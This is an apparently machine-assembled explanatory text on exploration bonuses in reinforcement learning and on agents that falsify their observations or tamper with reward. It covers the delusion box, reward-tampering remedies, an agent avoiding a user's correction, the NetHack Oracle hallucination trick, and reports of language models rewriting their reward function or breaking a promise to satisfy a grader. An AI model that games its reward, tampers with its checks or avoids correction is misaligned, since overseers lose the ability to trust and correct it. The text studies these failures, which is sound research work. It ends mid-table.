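The bonus does not fade at the television because its pictures are as unpredictable as a coin toss. Suppose it shows one of two pictures, coded 0 and 1, with equal probability. The best possible prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is always 0.25, however long the agent watches. The corridors become predictable, so their bonus falls towards 0. With γ = 0.99, watching forever is worth 0.25β/(1 − 0.99), or 25β. If β exceeds 0.04, that is more than a goal worth 1, even if the goal is one step away.

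The agent's control over the channel made the trap harder to avoid. Inverse-dynamics features can leave out a flickering screen that the agent can't influence. But when the agent's action changes the picture, the features must include information about the picture so that the action can be inferred. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes this "remote control" as the weakness of the method.

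The same trap arose unintentionally in Montezuma's Revenge. Researchers often make Atari games slightly random by having the game repeat the previous action with a probability of 25%, so that agents cannot memorise a sequence of moves. An agent near a doorway then cannot predict whether its next step will take it through. Burda and colleagues found that an agent given a bonus for failing to predict the next screen ended up walking back and forth between two rooms. It scored 400 points, while an agent with no bonus scored 2,497.

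### Random network distillation

Their remedy, random network distillation (RND), gives the agent a prediction problem that always has a definite answer. It uses two networks. The first, the target, starts with random weights and never changes. It turns each screen into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. The second, the predictor, trains to produce the same list from the same screen. The bonus is the squared distance between the two lists:

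r_int = ‖predictor(screen) − target(screen)‖²

The predictor's error is low on screens like those it was trained on and high on new ones, so the bonus measures novelty. Neither network has to predict the next screen, so random transitions do not add to the error. The predictor could, however, learn to match the target on every input, which would remove the bonus everywhere. Burda and colleagues tested for this with images of handwritten digits. A predictor trained mostly on zeros made large errors on another digit, and these errors shrank with more training examples of that digit.

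The experimenters gave the external reward a coefficient of 2 and the internal reward a coefficient of 1, so β was 0.5. Before applying these weights, they clipped each external reward to between −1 and 1 and divided the internal reward by a running estimate of how much its return varied.

The agent learned a separate value function for each reward and added the two predictions. This let the experimenters use a discount factor of 0.999 for the external reward and 0.99 for the internal one. With these settings, an external reward 500 steps away keeps 61% of its value, and an internal bonus of 0.1 on every step forever is worth 10, rather than the 100 it would be worth at 0.999. Raising the external discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the results, but raising the internal one as well made them worse.

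The external return stopped at "game over", but the internal return carried on into the next game. If the internal return stopped there too, the agent would be too cautious to attempt a difficult jump towards an unseen room. If the external return carried on, the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and do it again. A programming error once made the external return carry on, and the team noticed only because the agent's predictions of external reward looked oddly periodic.

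Burda and colleagues tested the same learner on six games with sparse rewards, using RND, the next-screen bonus, or no bonus. The standard run used about 2 billion frames, roughly a year of continuous play.

| Game | No bonus | Next-screen prediction error | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
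| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

RND was the first method to beat the average human at Montezuma's Revenge without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. A larger experiment averaged about 10,000 points, and one long run found all 24 rooms and passed the first level once, scoring 17,500 points. RND's gains were large on three of the six games and small or absent on the others.

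The agent opened doors as soon as it had keys, because each door brought points at once, so it rarely had two keys left for the end of the level. The bonus for seeing what lay further on was too small to outweigh those early points. Once the agent had collected all the points it knew how to get, it often began to take risks, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stayed rare in its experience because they are hard to reach, so the agent kept receiving a bonus for them.

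RND is immune to randomness in what happens next, but an endless supply of new pictures still traps the agent, although OpenAI described RND as immune to the noisy TV. In tests for *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), a noisy square showed a new random pattern on each visit. RND's predictor had not been trained on these patterns, so the agent got stuck there, as did an agent rewarded for raw prediction error. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an RND agent spent two to four times as long in a room with a noisy television as an agent trained to reach a given goal. The television reduced the two agents' success by similar amounts, about 11% and 8%.

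Count bonuses have the same weakness in a milder form. Watching k equally likely pictures for T steps earns a total bonus of about 2√(kT), so an agent earns ten times as much from a television with 100 channels as from a still picture. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyzes a small environment with four possible observations, in which an agent with a count bonus earns more over a long enough period by keeping a random display running than by making an informative inspection.

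Rewarding an agent for improving its predictions avoids the trap in principle, because predictions of pure noise never improve. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 1991. Improvement is hard to measure, however, when each observation is noisy. An early version that judged improvement from a single sample did worse on average than random exploration in the *Curiosity-Critic* tests. A newer version from *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) made progress in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million.

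Some recent agents no longer add a bonus to the score. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a tree search to explore and trains the policy separately. The search found a previously unknown bug in Montezuma's Revenge. An agent that carries a key and jumps from a rope onto a certain platform loses the key and gains points. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the agent can repeat this forever without leaving the level. The agent's developers had to detect and discard the runs that used the bug. The points were external reward, so lowering β would only have made the bug more attractive to the agent.

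### Help on some games, harm on others

Progress on Montezuma's Revenge did not reliably carry over to other Atari games. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) added several bonuses to the same learner, tuned each one on Montezuma's Revenge, and trained all of them for 200 million frames. On that game the bonuses clearly beat ε-greedy exploration, and the 2016 pseudo-count did as well as the newer methods, reaching about 5,000 points. On five of the six hard games, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy. On easier games, where ordinary play already finds points, the pseudo-count did worse than ε-greedy on every game except Seaquest, while RND and the prediction-error bonus only matched ε-greedy.

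The test was somewhat unfair to RND because it used a tenth of the frames in the original experiments and left out the separate value functions and other techniques that had come with the bonus. It still shows that much of the apparent progress came from better learners and longer training.

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) reported a similar result from a larger comparison, which covered 61 Atari games. An RND agent outscored an agent trained on the score alone with probability 0.49 (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52).

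A bonus can also fail when it becomes nearly the same everywhere. In *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015), a prediction-error bonus lowered the score on the game Q\*bert. The predictor could not adapt quickly after an abrupt change in the game, so almost every screen earned the same bonus.

### A fixed or a falling weight

A potential-based reward would leave the best policy unchanged, but none of these bonuses has that form, so designers have to limit the bonus in other ways. The simplest is to choose one β and keep it fixed. This guarantees nothing about the final policy, and finding the right value takes a full training run for each one tried.

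Chen and colleagues made that search on a selection of games and found no value that worked on all of them. Making the two rewards about the same size helped a lot in James Bond and hurt in Yars' Revenge. Chen and colleagues also used a small navigation task, where they placed red dots at new random positions along a bottom corridor each episode. An RND agent spent its time among the dots and did worse than an agent that ignored novelty and went for the goal at the top.

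Long tasks make the bonus's weight harder to set. If an agent is independently uncertain about each of H steps, its uncertainty about the total grows as √H, but the sum of the bonuses added at each step grows as H. Over 100 steps, the sum is ten times too large. *Count Counts* (2025), which uses a count-based bonus to train language models on reasoning problems, corrects for this. It also filters the bonus and scales it down so that it does not outweigh the reward for a right answer.

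The second option is to lower β as training goes on, which removes the bonus's bias once β reaches 0 but does not ensure that the agent finds the best policy. Someone has to choose the schedule before knowing how long the game will need exploration. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a falling weight did better overall than a fixed one across the 61 games, but it brought no gain on the games where RND helps most. Some games, such as Carnival, seemed to need more exploration late in training, when the schedule provides less. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the hand-made schedule with an evolutionary search over how both weights should change.

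### Thirty-two weights and a way to choose

Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) trained a single agent, Agent57, to follow 32 policies, each with its own β and discount factor. Policies with a high β explore and give little weight to distant rewards, while those with a β near 0 are trained mainly on the game score and give distant rewards more weight, with discount factors up to 0.9999.

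The agent's internal reward multiplies two kinds of novelty. One compares the screen with others from the same episode and resets when a new episode begins. The other is the RND bonus, which fades over the whole of training but is kept between 1 and 5 when used as a multiplier. The internal reward therefore never fades away, and the agent relies on policies that ignore it to keep it subordinate to the external reward.

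Each policy's value estimate has two parts, from two separate networks:

Q = Q_ext + β·Q_int

A test called "random coin" showed why the networks should be separate. The agent and a coin start at random positions in an empty room, and touching the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With β = 0, the best policy is to go straight to the coin. With a large β, the best policy is to visit every other square and avoid the coin, because touching it would end the exploration. When one network had to learn both, the policy with β = 0 got worse at reaching the coin as the largest β in the family rose. With two networks, that policy stayed reliable over a far wider range of values for the largest β. The same conflict had made the earlier version of the agent fail at Surround, where trapping the opponent earns a point but returns the player to a familiar starting position.

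A controller chooses which policy to follow in each episode using a multi-armed bandit, a method for choosing among options with uncertain payoffs. During training, it picks at random half the time and otherwise favours the policy with the highest external score over the last 160 episodes. A policy that plays for novelty therefore gets more use only if it also earns points. This strongly encourages high scores but does not guarantee that the final policy is the best one.

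Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 standard games. It did so on 51 of them within 5 billion frames and on the last, Skiing, after 78 billion, about 41 years of continuous play. An older agent given the controller but no internal reward beat the benchmark on 54 games and had a higher average score than Agent57. Much of the improvement therefore came from choosing the discount factor for each game, and the curiosity bonus mattered most for the few remaining games.

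### A rule against losing points

The training objective in Chen and colleagues' method, EIPO, is to find the policy with the highest combined return among those that get the highest possible external return. The bonus can therefore only affect the choice between policies that are equally good at the task.

A standard technique turns the condition into a price, α, for lost external return. The agent then trains on

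(1 + α)·r_ext + r_int

which is the usual weighted sum with β = 1/(1 + α). An α of 0 gives β = 1, and an α of 9 gives β = 0.1. If the button in the first example paid an internal reward of 1 per press, the agent would leave for the goal once α passed about 14.

The highest possible external return is unknown, so the method trains a second policy on the score alone and uses that policy's return instead. α rises when the curious policy earns fewer points than the second one, which makes the bonus count for less, and falls when it earns more. The guarantee holds only if the algorithm solves the problem exactly, and in practice the guarantee is only as good as the second policy. The method also requires training two policies instead of one and relies on an approximation that assumes the two behave similarly.

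On the 61 Atari games, EIPO had a 0.65 probability of outscoring an agent trained on the score alone (interval 0.62 to 0.67) and a 0.59 probability of outscoring an agent with the falling weight. On the games where RND already helped, EIPO's average was slightly higher than the best fixed-weight version's, but the intervals were so wide that the difference means little. A rival method that kept the two policies similar without the condition did no better than ordinary RND, so the condition seems to account for the gain. The gains were less consistent when Chen and colleagues replaced RND with a prediction-error bonus, which suggests that the settings may need adjusting for each kind of bonus.

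### A weight for every situation

All of these methods give the bonus the same weight everywhere in the game at a given moment. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* lets the weight depend on the state, so that novelty can count for more near a locked door than in an empty corner:

r = r_ext + 0.001·β(state)·r_int

A small network sets β(state) between 0.1 and 2. After each batch of experience, it adjusts β to strengthen the correlation between the weighted bonus and the external return that followed. If bonuses in one region of the state space tend to come before success, β rises there relative to other regions.

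The method offers no guarantee, and its developers leave the theory to future work. Correlation is also weaker evidence than the score comparison that Agent57 and EIPO use. If only one door leads to the goal, every successful attempt passes through it, so a bonus at that door will come before success whether or not it helped the agent. However, the method adds only one small network and one extra update per round.

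The developers compared it with five fixed values of β on five small grid puzzles, with five runs each. On the four puzzles where the agent occasionally succeeded, it learned faster and more steadily than with fixed weights, but its final scores were not generally higher. In two puzzles with doors, β drifted down towards its minimum as the agent mastered the task. The fifth puzzle was a large empty room in which nearly every attempt earned nothing. This left almost no successes for the method to correlate with, so β stayed near its starting value of 1, and the method did no better than a fixed weight.

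## Agents that falsify their own observations: the delusion box and the NetHack oracle

A well-chosen β keeps the agent working on the task only if the external reward measures performance on the task. That reward is computed from an observation, such as a camera image or the symbols on a game screen. An agent that can alter this observation can collect external reward without doing the task, whatever weight the designers give to its internal reward. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) presents this possibility as a thought experiment.

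### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau divide the world into an inner environment, which is the world in the ordinary sense, and a delusion box, which lets the agent change its observations before they reach it. With every action, the agent also sends the box a program. The box runs the program on the latest observation from the inner environment and passes the result to the agent. At first the program leaves every observation unchanged. The inner environment cannot read the program.

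The agents follow AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an optimal learner, which no computer could run exactly. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far and takes the action with the highest expected value. Ring and Orseau compare four versions, which differ only in what they value and how much weight they give to the future.

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
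|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward number in its observation | Sets the number to 1, the maximum, on every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching a goal, the sooner the better | Produces the shortest series of observations that counts |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many possible environments as it can | Does not use it consistently |

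For the reward-seeking agent, let P be the probability it assigns to the box being there, and let r̄ be the average reward it could earn honestly. Setting the reward to 1 is worth at least P. Leaving the box alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes that the agent would earn the maximum if there were no box. The first exceeds the second when

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that can earn 0.5 honestly will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists, and one that can earn 0.9 will use it by the time it is 91% sure. Exploration can bring this probability as close to 1 as necessary, so doing well at the honest task delays the switch but doesn't prevent it.

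The goal-seeking agent may need far less certainty. Each step of delay halves the value of its goal. If one false observation is enough to count as success and the honest route takes ten steps, the box is worth P/2 and the honest route is worth 1/1,024. The agent then uses the box if P exceeds 1/512.

An ideal predictor makes fewer mistakes in a simple world than in a complicated one, so the prediction-seeking agent makes its world simple and would do best in front of a blank screen. This weakness is the opposite of the one that kept curious agents watching the noisy television.

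The knowledge-seeking agent learns nothing about the world from a program it wrote itself. It can confirm from the box's output that the box exists, but it has to let the real observations through to learn about the world outside it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that the box must be unable to produce random output and that the world must still contain something the agent cannot predict. If the box could generate random pictures, the agent could build its own noisy television. A designer would also rarely want an agent that values only knowledge.

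Ring and Orseau call their results statements with arguments because most of them are not formally proved. The arguments assume that the agent plans perfectly, has explored enough to believe in the box, assigns value based only on its history of observations, and has nothing to lose by ignoring the world.

The second half of the paper drops that last assumption by letting the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box already gets the maximum reward on every step, so only a change to its program can make it worse off. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case, the best such agent behaves exactly like one whose only goal is to survive. It overwrites only the reward in its observations, so it can still watch for threats. In the popular account of Olds and Milner's experiment, the rats neglected themselves to keep pressing the pedal, whereas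 this agent would protect itself and its access to the delusion box.

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their whole observation, so they can no longer observe the real environment. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first seek safety, for example by hiding or eliminating threats, and use the box afterwards.

### Valuing the state of the world

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) changes what the agent values. The agent infers a model of the world from its observations and actions, then calculates utility from the state of that model. Hibbard uses his dogs as an example. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, so he judges that they are reasonably happy. Because he cares about the dogs and not the sight of them, he has a reason to avoid anything that would make his beliefs about them less accurate.

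He tested the idea on paper in a world with three on/off variables. The agent sees two of them and scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite the two it sees with any values. The world follows a fixed pattern, except that on each step one variable has a 1% chance of taking the wrong value. The hidden variable always repeats the previous value of a visible one, so an agent that keeps observing is always right. An agent that overwrites its observations has to extrapolate from the pattern, and its guesses get worse as errors accumulate. It would be right about 96% of the time after seven steps without real observations, about 72% after seventy, and eventually no more often than chance. The agent predicts this loss, so it doesn't overwrite its observations.

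This reason to keep observing disappears in a world without chance, where an agent with a perfect model loses nothing if it stops observing. Hibbard also works through two examples but doesn't give a general proof. The larger difficulty is that the designers have to describe what they want before the agent has learned its model. A utility of "1 when John Smith is healthy" works only if the learned model contains something that matches John Smith and something that matches his health.

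The agent's model also has to be accurate. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, replies that an agent with a bad model will fail in simpler ways first, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. That addresses gross errors, but even a good model can cause trouble if training changes how it encodes information. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a model may encode 90% confidence in something as (0.9, 0.1) and, after further training, as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that uses those numbers would then reward the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed.

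### Treating reward as evidence

Often nobody can write down the utility function that Hibbard's method needs. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, therefore keep the reward signal but change its role. Their agent treats each reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function and tries to bring about states of the world with high utility. A chess program that receives 1 after each win would come to believe that winning is what counts.

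On its own, this does not stop the agent from tampering. Suppose the chess program gives a probability of 2/3 to a theory in which a lost game has a utility of −1, and 1/3 to a theory in which it has a utility of +1. An undecided game is worth 0 under both. The program could lose on purpose and jam its reward sensor at 1. The second theory predicts a reading of 1 after a loss and the first rules it out, so the program would conclude that the loss had a utility of +1. It can foresee this, so it values the plan at 1 and prefers it to an undecided game.

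Everitt and Hutter's remedy allows the program to take only actions for which two predictions agree. One predicts which reward the program will observe, given what it knows about its sensors, and the other predicts which reward it ought to observe, given its theories about utility. If the program loses with a jammed sensor, it is certain to observe a 1, but its theories give a 1 a probability of only 1/3, so it cannot take this action. Losing with a working sensor is allowed, but its value is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the program prefers the undecided game.

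Everitt and Hutter prove that, under this rule, the value of an action depends only on the states of the world it may lead to, weighted by the agent's present theories, and not on the observed reward. The agent still learns from the rewards it receives, but it cannot plan to change its theories in a direction it chooses. They compare this with looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change how likely you think it is that there is milk, although seeing the milk should. Jamming the sensor is like holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes while you look.

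The designers do not need to list the actions that count as tampering, which is the method's main attraction. Everitt and Hutter tested it in a toy problem with 20 states, combining five situations with four sensor conditions: working, reversed, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3. An ordinary reward-seeking agent always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states with a working sensor.

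The proof covers an agent that takes a single action and receives a single reward. It also requires the two predictions to agree whenever the sensor works, and it is an open question how to build an agent that meets this condition in a complicated world. The rule removes the incentive to tamper but does not forbid all tampering. In an undecided game both theories predict 0, so a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test, although the agent would gain nothing and learn nothing from it. The rule can also work only against tampering that the agent foresees.

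### Judging plans by the present reward function

An agent might also tamper with the program that turns observations into reward. Everitt and colleagues study this in a small grid where an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. On each step it receives

reward = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area)

Suppose the designers set a to 1 and b to −1, but each setting has a tile on the grid that flips its sign when the agent steps on it. If one diamond and three rocks are within reach, an honest agent earns 1 per step. An agent that steps on the rock tile and then brings in everything earns 4 per step, so an ordinary reward-seeking agent will do that.

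The remedy is for the agent to score every imagined future with its current reward function. Under the current settings, a goal area with one diamond and three rocks is worth 1 − 3 = −2, even in a future where the agent has flipped the tile. Tampering with the settings no longer raises the score. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing programs that could rewrite any part of themselves.

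This leaves open whether the agent should take into account that, after a change, it would act on the new settings. The choice matters when the initial settings are wrong. In a second version of the grid, the reward function at first favours rocks, and a user corrects it if the agent passes by. An agent that takes its own future changes into account foresees that it would stop collecting rocks once corrected, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting them. An agent that plans as if its settings would never change has no reason to avoid the user. It passes by, receives the correction and gathers diamonds, as the designers intended.

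But the second design does not protect its settings from accidents. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in an earlier version of the same paper, note that such an agent would walk over the tiles if they lay on its shortest path, and so reverse its own goal. They also imagine such an agent that can start an unstoppable diamond-making process. It would do so even if it could predict that the user wanted only a million diamonds, because its current reward function gives reward for every diamond.

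The method also needs an agent that can use its reward function to score any imagined state. Many planning agents cannot do this, and instead learn to predict reward from the rewards they have received. The earlier version of the paper warns that the two approaches look deceptively similar. If an agent that learns to predict reward steps on the tiles a couple of times by accident, its model learns that this brings reward, and the agent will plan to do it again.

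The method also doesn't solve the delusion box problem. In a third version of the grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds to its own camera. The reward function is unchanged, and it gives a high score to a goal area seen through the altered camera, in imagined futures as well as real ones. Ring and Orseau similarly argue that Schmidhuber's self-rewriting program would still use the box.

Everitt and colleagues therefore combine present-reward evaluation with a way to protect the observations. One way, proposed by Hibbard, is to base reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. Another is to use a reward function that takes the whole record of observations and actions as input, so it can account for the agent's detour to pick up the fake diamonds. They prove that such a function exists whenever some fixed way of behaving reliably does the task. But the function in their proof rewards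 the agent for following that behaviour exactly, and a designer who knew the behaviour could program it directly.

### Do trained agents pursue reward at all?

These remedies are for an agent that chooses actions because of the reward it expects. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training will not usually produce such a reward optimiser. Turner uses the term for an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward.

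Turner's argument starts from policy-gradient training, which adjusts a policy directly. When a reward arrives, the training makes the decisions that led to it more likely in similar situations. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a bin. Training then strengthens the decisions involved in recognising trash, picking it up and finding the bin. Later the robot learns that the button triggers the training. Turner sees no reason why it would then seize the button, since no reward has ever followed from an attempt to get at it. A robot that aims to clear up trash could also foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the trash where it is. Turner gives a similar explanation of why most people do not set out to become addicts.

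There are objections to two familiar arguments that trained agents will aim at reward. The first argument relies on proofs that some learning methods converge on the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that these proofs assume an agent that keeps trying everything, which no agent in the real world could survive doing. The second argument is that training selects for high reward. But training selects equally for whatever goes along with reward. If the goal in every training task is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red things. Similarly, evolution selected animals for reproductive fitness without producing animals that aim at fitness.

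The essay is consistent with Ring and Orseau. Turner agrees that AIXI would seek reward, because it is defined to do so, but doubts that training will produce anything like AIXI. He later added a note limiting the essay to methods in which the agent does not plan with a model of the world.

Whether a planning agent optimises reward depends on how it evaluates outcomes. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern objected to Turner that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise reward. A Go program that searches for winning moves using a built-in test for a win plainly does. But many planning agents have no such test and learn from experience which outcomes to value. Steve Byrnes discussed these agents in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, before Turner's essay appeared.

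In Byrnes's account, an unexpected reward makes the agent value whatever it was thinking about at that moment. This could be food, company, or the reward signal itself, if the agent knows it has one. Byrnes therefore takes seriously the possibility of a weak drive to wirehead, in which the agent would like more reward, all else being equal. He considers a strong drive, in which the agent cares only about reward, much less likely, because the agent will have come to value other things too.

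The order in which an agent learns things also matters. A child learns early that candy predicts a pleasant reward, and much later that certain signals in the brain predict the same reward. By then the candy already predicts it fully, so the prediction error is zero and the child doesn't learn to value the signals. But learning may favour simple cues that come straight from the senses, and a reward signal could be one of these. Byrnes concludes that a robot with a reward button might or might not try to take it.

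The two accounts are more alike than their titles suggest, because in both the outcome depends on what happened while the agent's values were forming. Turner accepts that a robot that hit the button while exploring would become more likely to hit it again, and he advises keeping the button away until the robot can foresee the effects of hitting it. The agent in Everitt and Hutter's example that steps on the settings tiles by accident is in the same position.

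Turner had argued that reward was unlikely to become an agent's main goal because the agent would not know about reward early in training. But a language model has read about reward before its reinforcement learning begins. In a later essay, Turner withdraws the argument and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it by itself. He distinguishes reward-seeking from the common behavior of gaming a task, such as writing the expected test results into a program. As evidence, he cites an Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which a model rewrote its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

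Turner also says he would be proved wrong by a system that, after ordinary training, tampers with its reward signal and chooses reward over the finished task more than 70% of the time. Højmark and colleagues found that the beliefs of OpenAI's o3 about its grader strongly affected whether it broke a promise. This result comes only partway to meeting Turner's test, because o3 broke the promise in order to finish its task and did not tamper with its reward signal.

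### The oracle in NetHack

An agent can falsify its observations without any such beliefs, because it may find the trick by trial and error. This happened in NetHack, a dungeon game with about 50 levels. In one standard task, the agent has to get next to a character called the Oracle, who is somewhere between the fifth and ninth levels. The task's reward function tests for success by checking whether the Oracle's symbol is in a cell near the agent's own symbol.

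Very few agents get that far by chance, so a group led by Martin Klissarov and Pierluca D'Oro added an internal reward. Their method, Motif (2023), gives the language model Llama 2 pairs of messages that the game displays and collects its judgments on them. It then condenses these judgments into a reward function and trains a separate agent on the result. The language model does not play the game. D'Oro, in *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, reports what happened with each reward:

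| Reward | Runs that met the Oracle condition | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | None | Learned nothing |
| Internal reward only | None | Explored and played cautiously |
| Sum of the two | About 30% | Met the condition without reaching the Oracle's level |

The group discovered the last result only by watching the successful runs. The agent stayed alive for thousands of steps until a yellow mold appeared, a monster whose corpse causes hallucinations. It killed the mold and ate the corpse. A hallucinating player sees each monster as a random character from anywhere in the game. The agent then waited for a monster to come close and, against its usual habit, did not attack. The condition was met when the monster happened to look like the Oracle.

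A reader who knew the game doubted that this could work. NetHack has about 385 types of monster, so a hallucination looks like the Oracle about once in 385 times. It would take about 137 turns to have a 30% chance of seeing the Oracle, since 1 − (384/385)¹³⁷ is 0.30, and a beginner's character could not survive that long next to a hostile monster. The reader wondered whether the check accepted any character with the same symbol as the Oracle. About 80 characters share that symbol, and if the check accepted them all, the agent could have stood next to a shopkeeper.

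One of the two lead authors rechecked the code and the agent's behaviour and replied that the code does check for the Oracle specifically. The agent had found a safer way to wait. Pressing Enter changes what the hallucinating player sees without letting any game time pass, so the monster never gets a turn to attack. If each press shows a random monster, 137 presses give a 30% chance of seeing the Oracle and 885 give a 90% chance. The reader had also objected that a player who stays on the first level will starve. The author answered that the agent does go down some levels, though less hastily than agents trained on the game score, which tend to get surrounded and die.

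D'Oro classes the trick as wireheading and calls the way it arose misalignment by composition. The internal reward taught the agent to survive and fight, which it had to do to reach a yellow mold and use the corpse, but gave it no reason to look for an Oracle. The task reward gave it one, but an agent trained on the task reward alone never lived long enough to collect that reward. Another reader who had spoken to D'Oro said that reinforcement learning had found the trick and that the language model had not suggested it.

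The agents that stayed with the noisy television or circled on the bicycle were collecting an added reward instead of the task reward, whereas the NetHack agent used trickery to obtain the external reward itself. Lowering β would have made the agent less skilled without making the trick less attractive. A potential-based reward would not have removed the trick either, because it preserves the best policy for the external reward, which is the same for a hallucinated Oracle as for a real one. Present-reward evaluation would also have failed, because the agent never altered the reward function, which is the same reason it fails with the fake diamonds.

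Hibbard's approach fits this case better. An agent that has just eaten a hallucinogenic corpse has good evidence that the figure beside it is not the Oracle, so a reward based on its beliefs would stay low if its model of the game included the corpse's effects. In a game, the designers also have an easier remedy, because the program tracks which monster is really there and the check could use that record instead of the displayed symbol.

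When the group slightly reworded the instructions to Llama 2, the agent showed no tendency to use the trick and went down through the levels to find the Oracle, even though the task and its faulty check had not changed. D'Oro concludes that engineers may hardly be able to predict whether a system of this kind will behave as intended, and suspects that similar failures could appear when developers train chat models on several rewards at once. One task in one game is weak evidence for that wider claim, but it does show that testing each reward separately can miss a problem that appears only when the rewards are added together.

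## An agent trained inside its own model of a game

The NetHack agent relied on a trick that worked in the real game, but an agent that practises inside a learned model of a game can also find tricks that work only in the model. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent this way on a scenario from the shooting game Doom. In their first experiments, the agent learned to make fireballs vanish by moving in a certain way.

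### Vision, memory and controller

In the scenario, monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs, and the agent can move left, move right or stay put. The game gives no score, so the reward is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, or about 60 seconds. The task counts as solved when the average over 100 games exceeds 750 steps.

The agent has three parts. The vision part, V, compresses each screen into 64 numbers. The memory part, M, uses these numbers and the agent's action to predict the next screen's 64 numbers and whether the agent will be dead by then. M also keeps a running summary of the past, called its hidden state. The controller, C, chooses the action from a weighted sum of V's numbers and M's hidden state. V and M together have about 6 million adjustable weights, and C has 1,088.

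The training went as follows:

1. A player that moved at random played 10,000 games, which supplied the screens and actions.
2. V learned to compress the screens.
3. M learned to predict the next step of these games.
4. C practised against M alone. C chose an action, M predicted the result, C chose again, and so on until M put the chance of death above 50%.
5. Ha and Schmidhuber put C into the real game.

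C learned by a form of evolution. In each round, 64 versions of C played 16 imagined games each, and the versions that survived longest were used to produce the next 64.

Every reward in the fourth step was internal, because M determined how long the agent survived. C was not trained on survival in the real game, the external reward, so no weight β could have kept the internal reward subordinate to it.

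### Fireballs that never formed

In the first experiments, C found a way of moving that kept M's monsters from firing in some games. When a fireball began to form, C could move so that it disappeared. Moving this way has no such effect in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that this kind of policy usually fails in reality because it visits states unlike those in the training data, where the model is wrong. They add that C could read M's hidden state, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. In the terms of *AI Finds A Way*, the reward was reasonable but the environment, which consisted of the agent's own predictions, had a glitch.

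They addressed this by making the model more random. M assigns probabilities to many possible next screens and samples one according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how often it samples less likely screens. The table gives average survival for agents trained at different temperatures.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
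|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random player | – | 210 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agents almost always reached the limit in the model but did slightly worse than a random player in the real game. At 0.10, M's monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so reaching the limit took no skill in finding flaws. At 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and the agent did better in the real game than in training, though its scores there varied widely, with a standard deviation of 556 steps. At 1.30, the agent's scores were lower but varied less.

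The agent that scored highest in the model scored lowest in the real game, so a designer who had only the model's scores would have chosen the worst agent in the table. Finding the best temperature took tests in the real game.

### How a small error becomes a large one

In a hypothetical game with 100 positions, an agent earns 1 point for each step it survives, up to 2,100. It has a 1% chance of dying on each step in 99 of the positions, and a 0.2% chance in the last one, a sheltered corner. A learned model of the game is correct except at one of the 99 positions, where it predicts no chance of dying.

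| What the agent does | Survival predicted by the model | Real survival |
|---|---|---|
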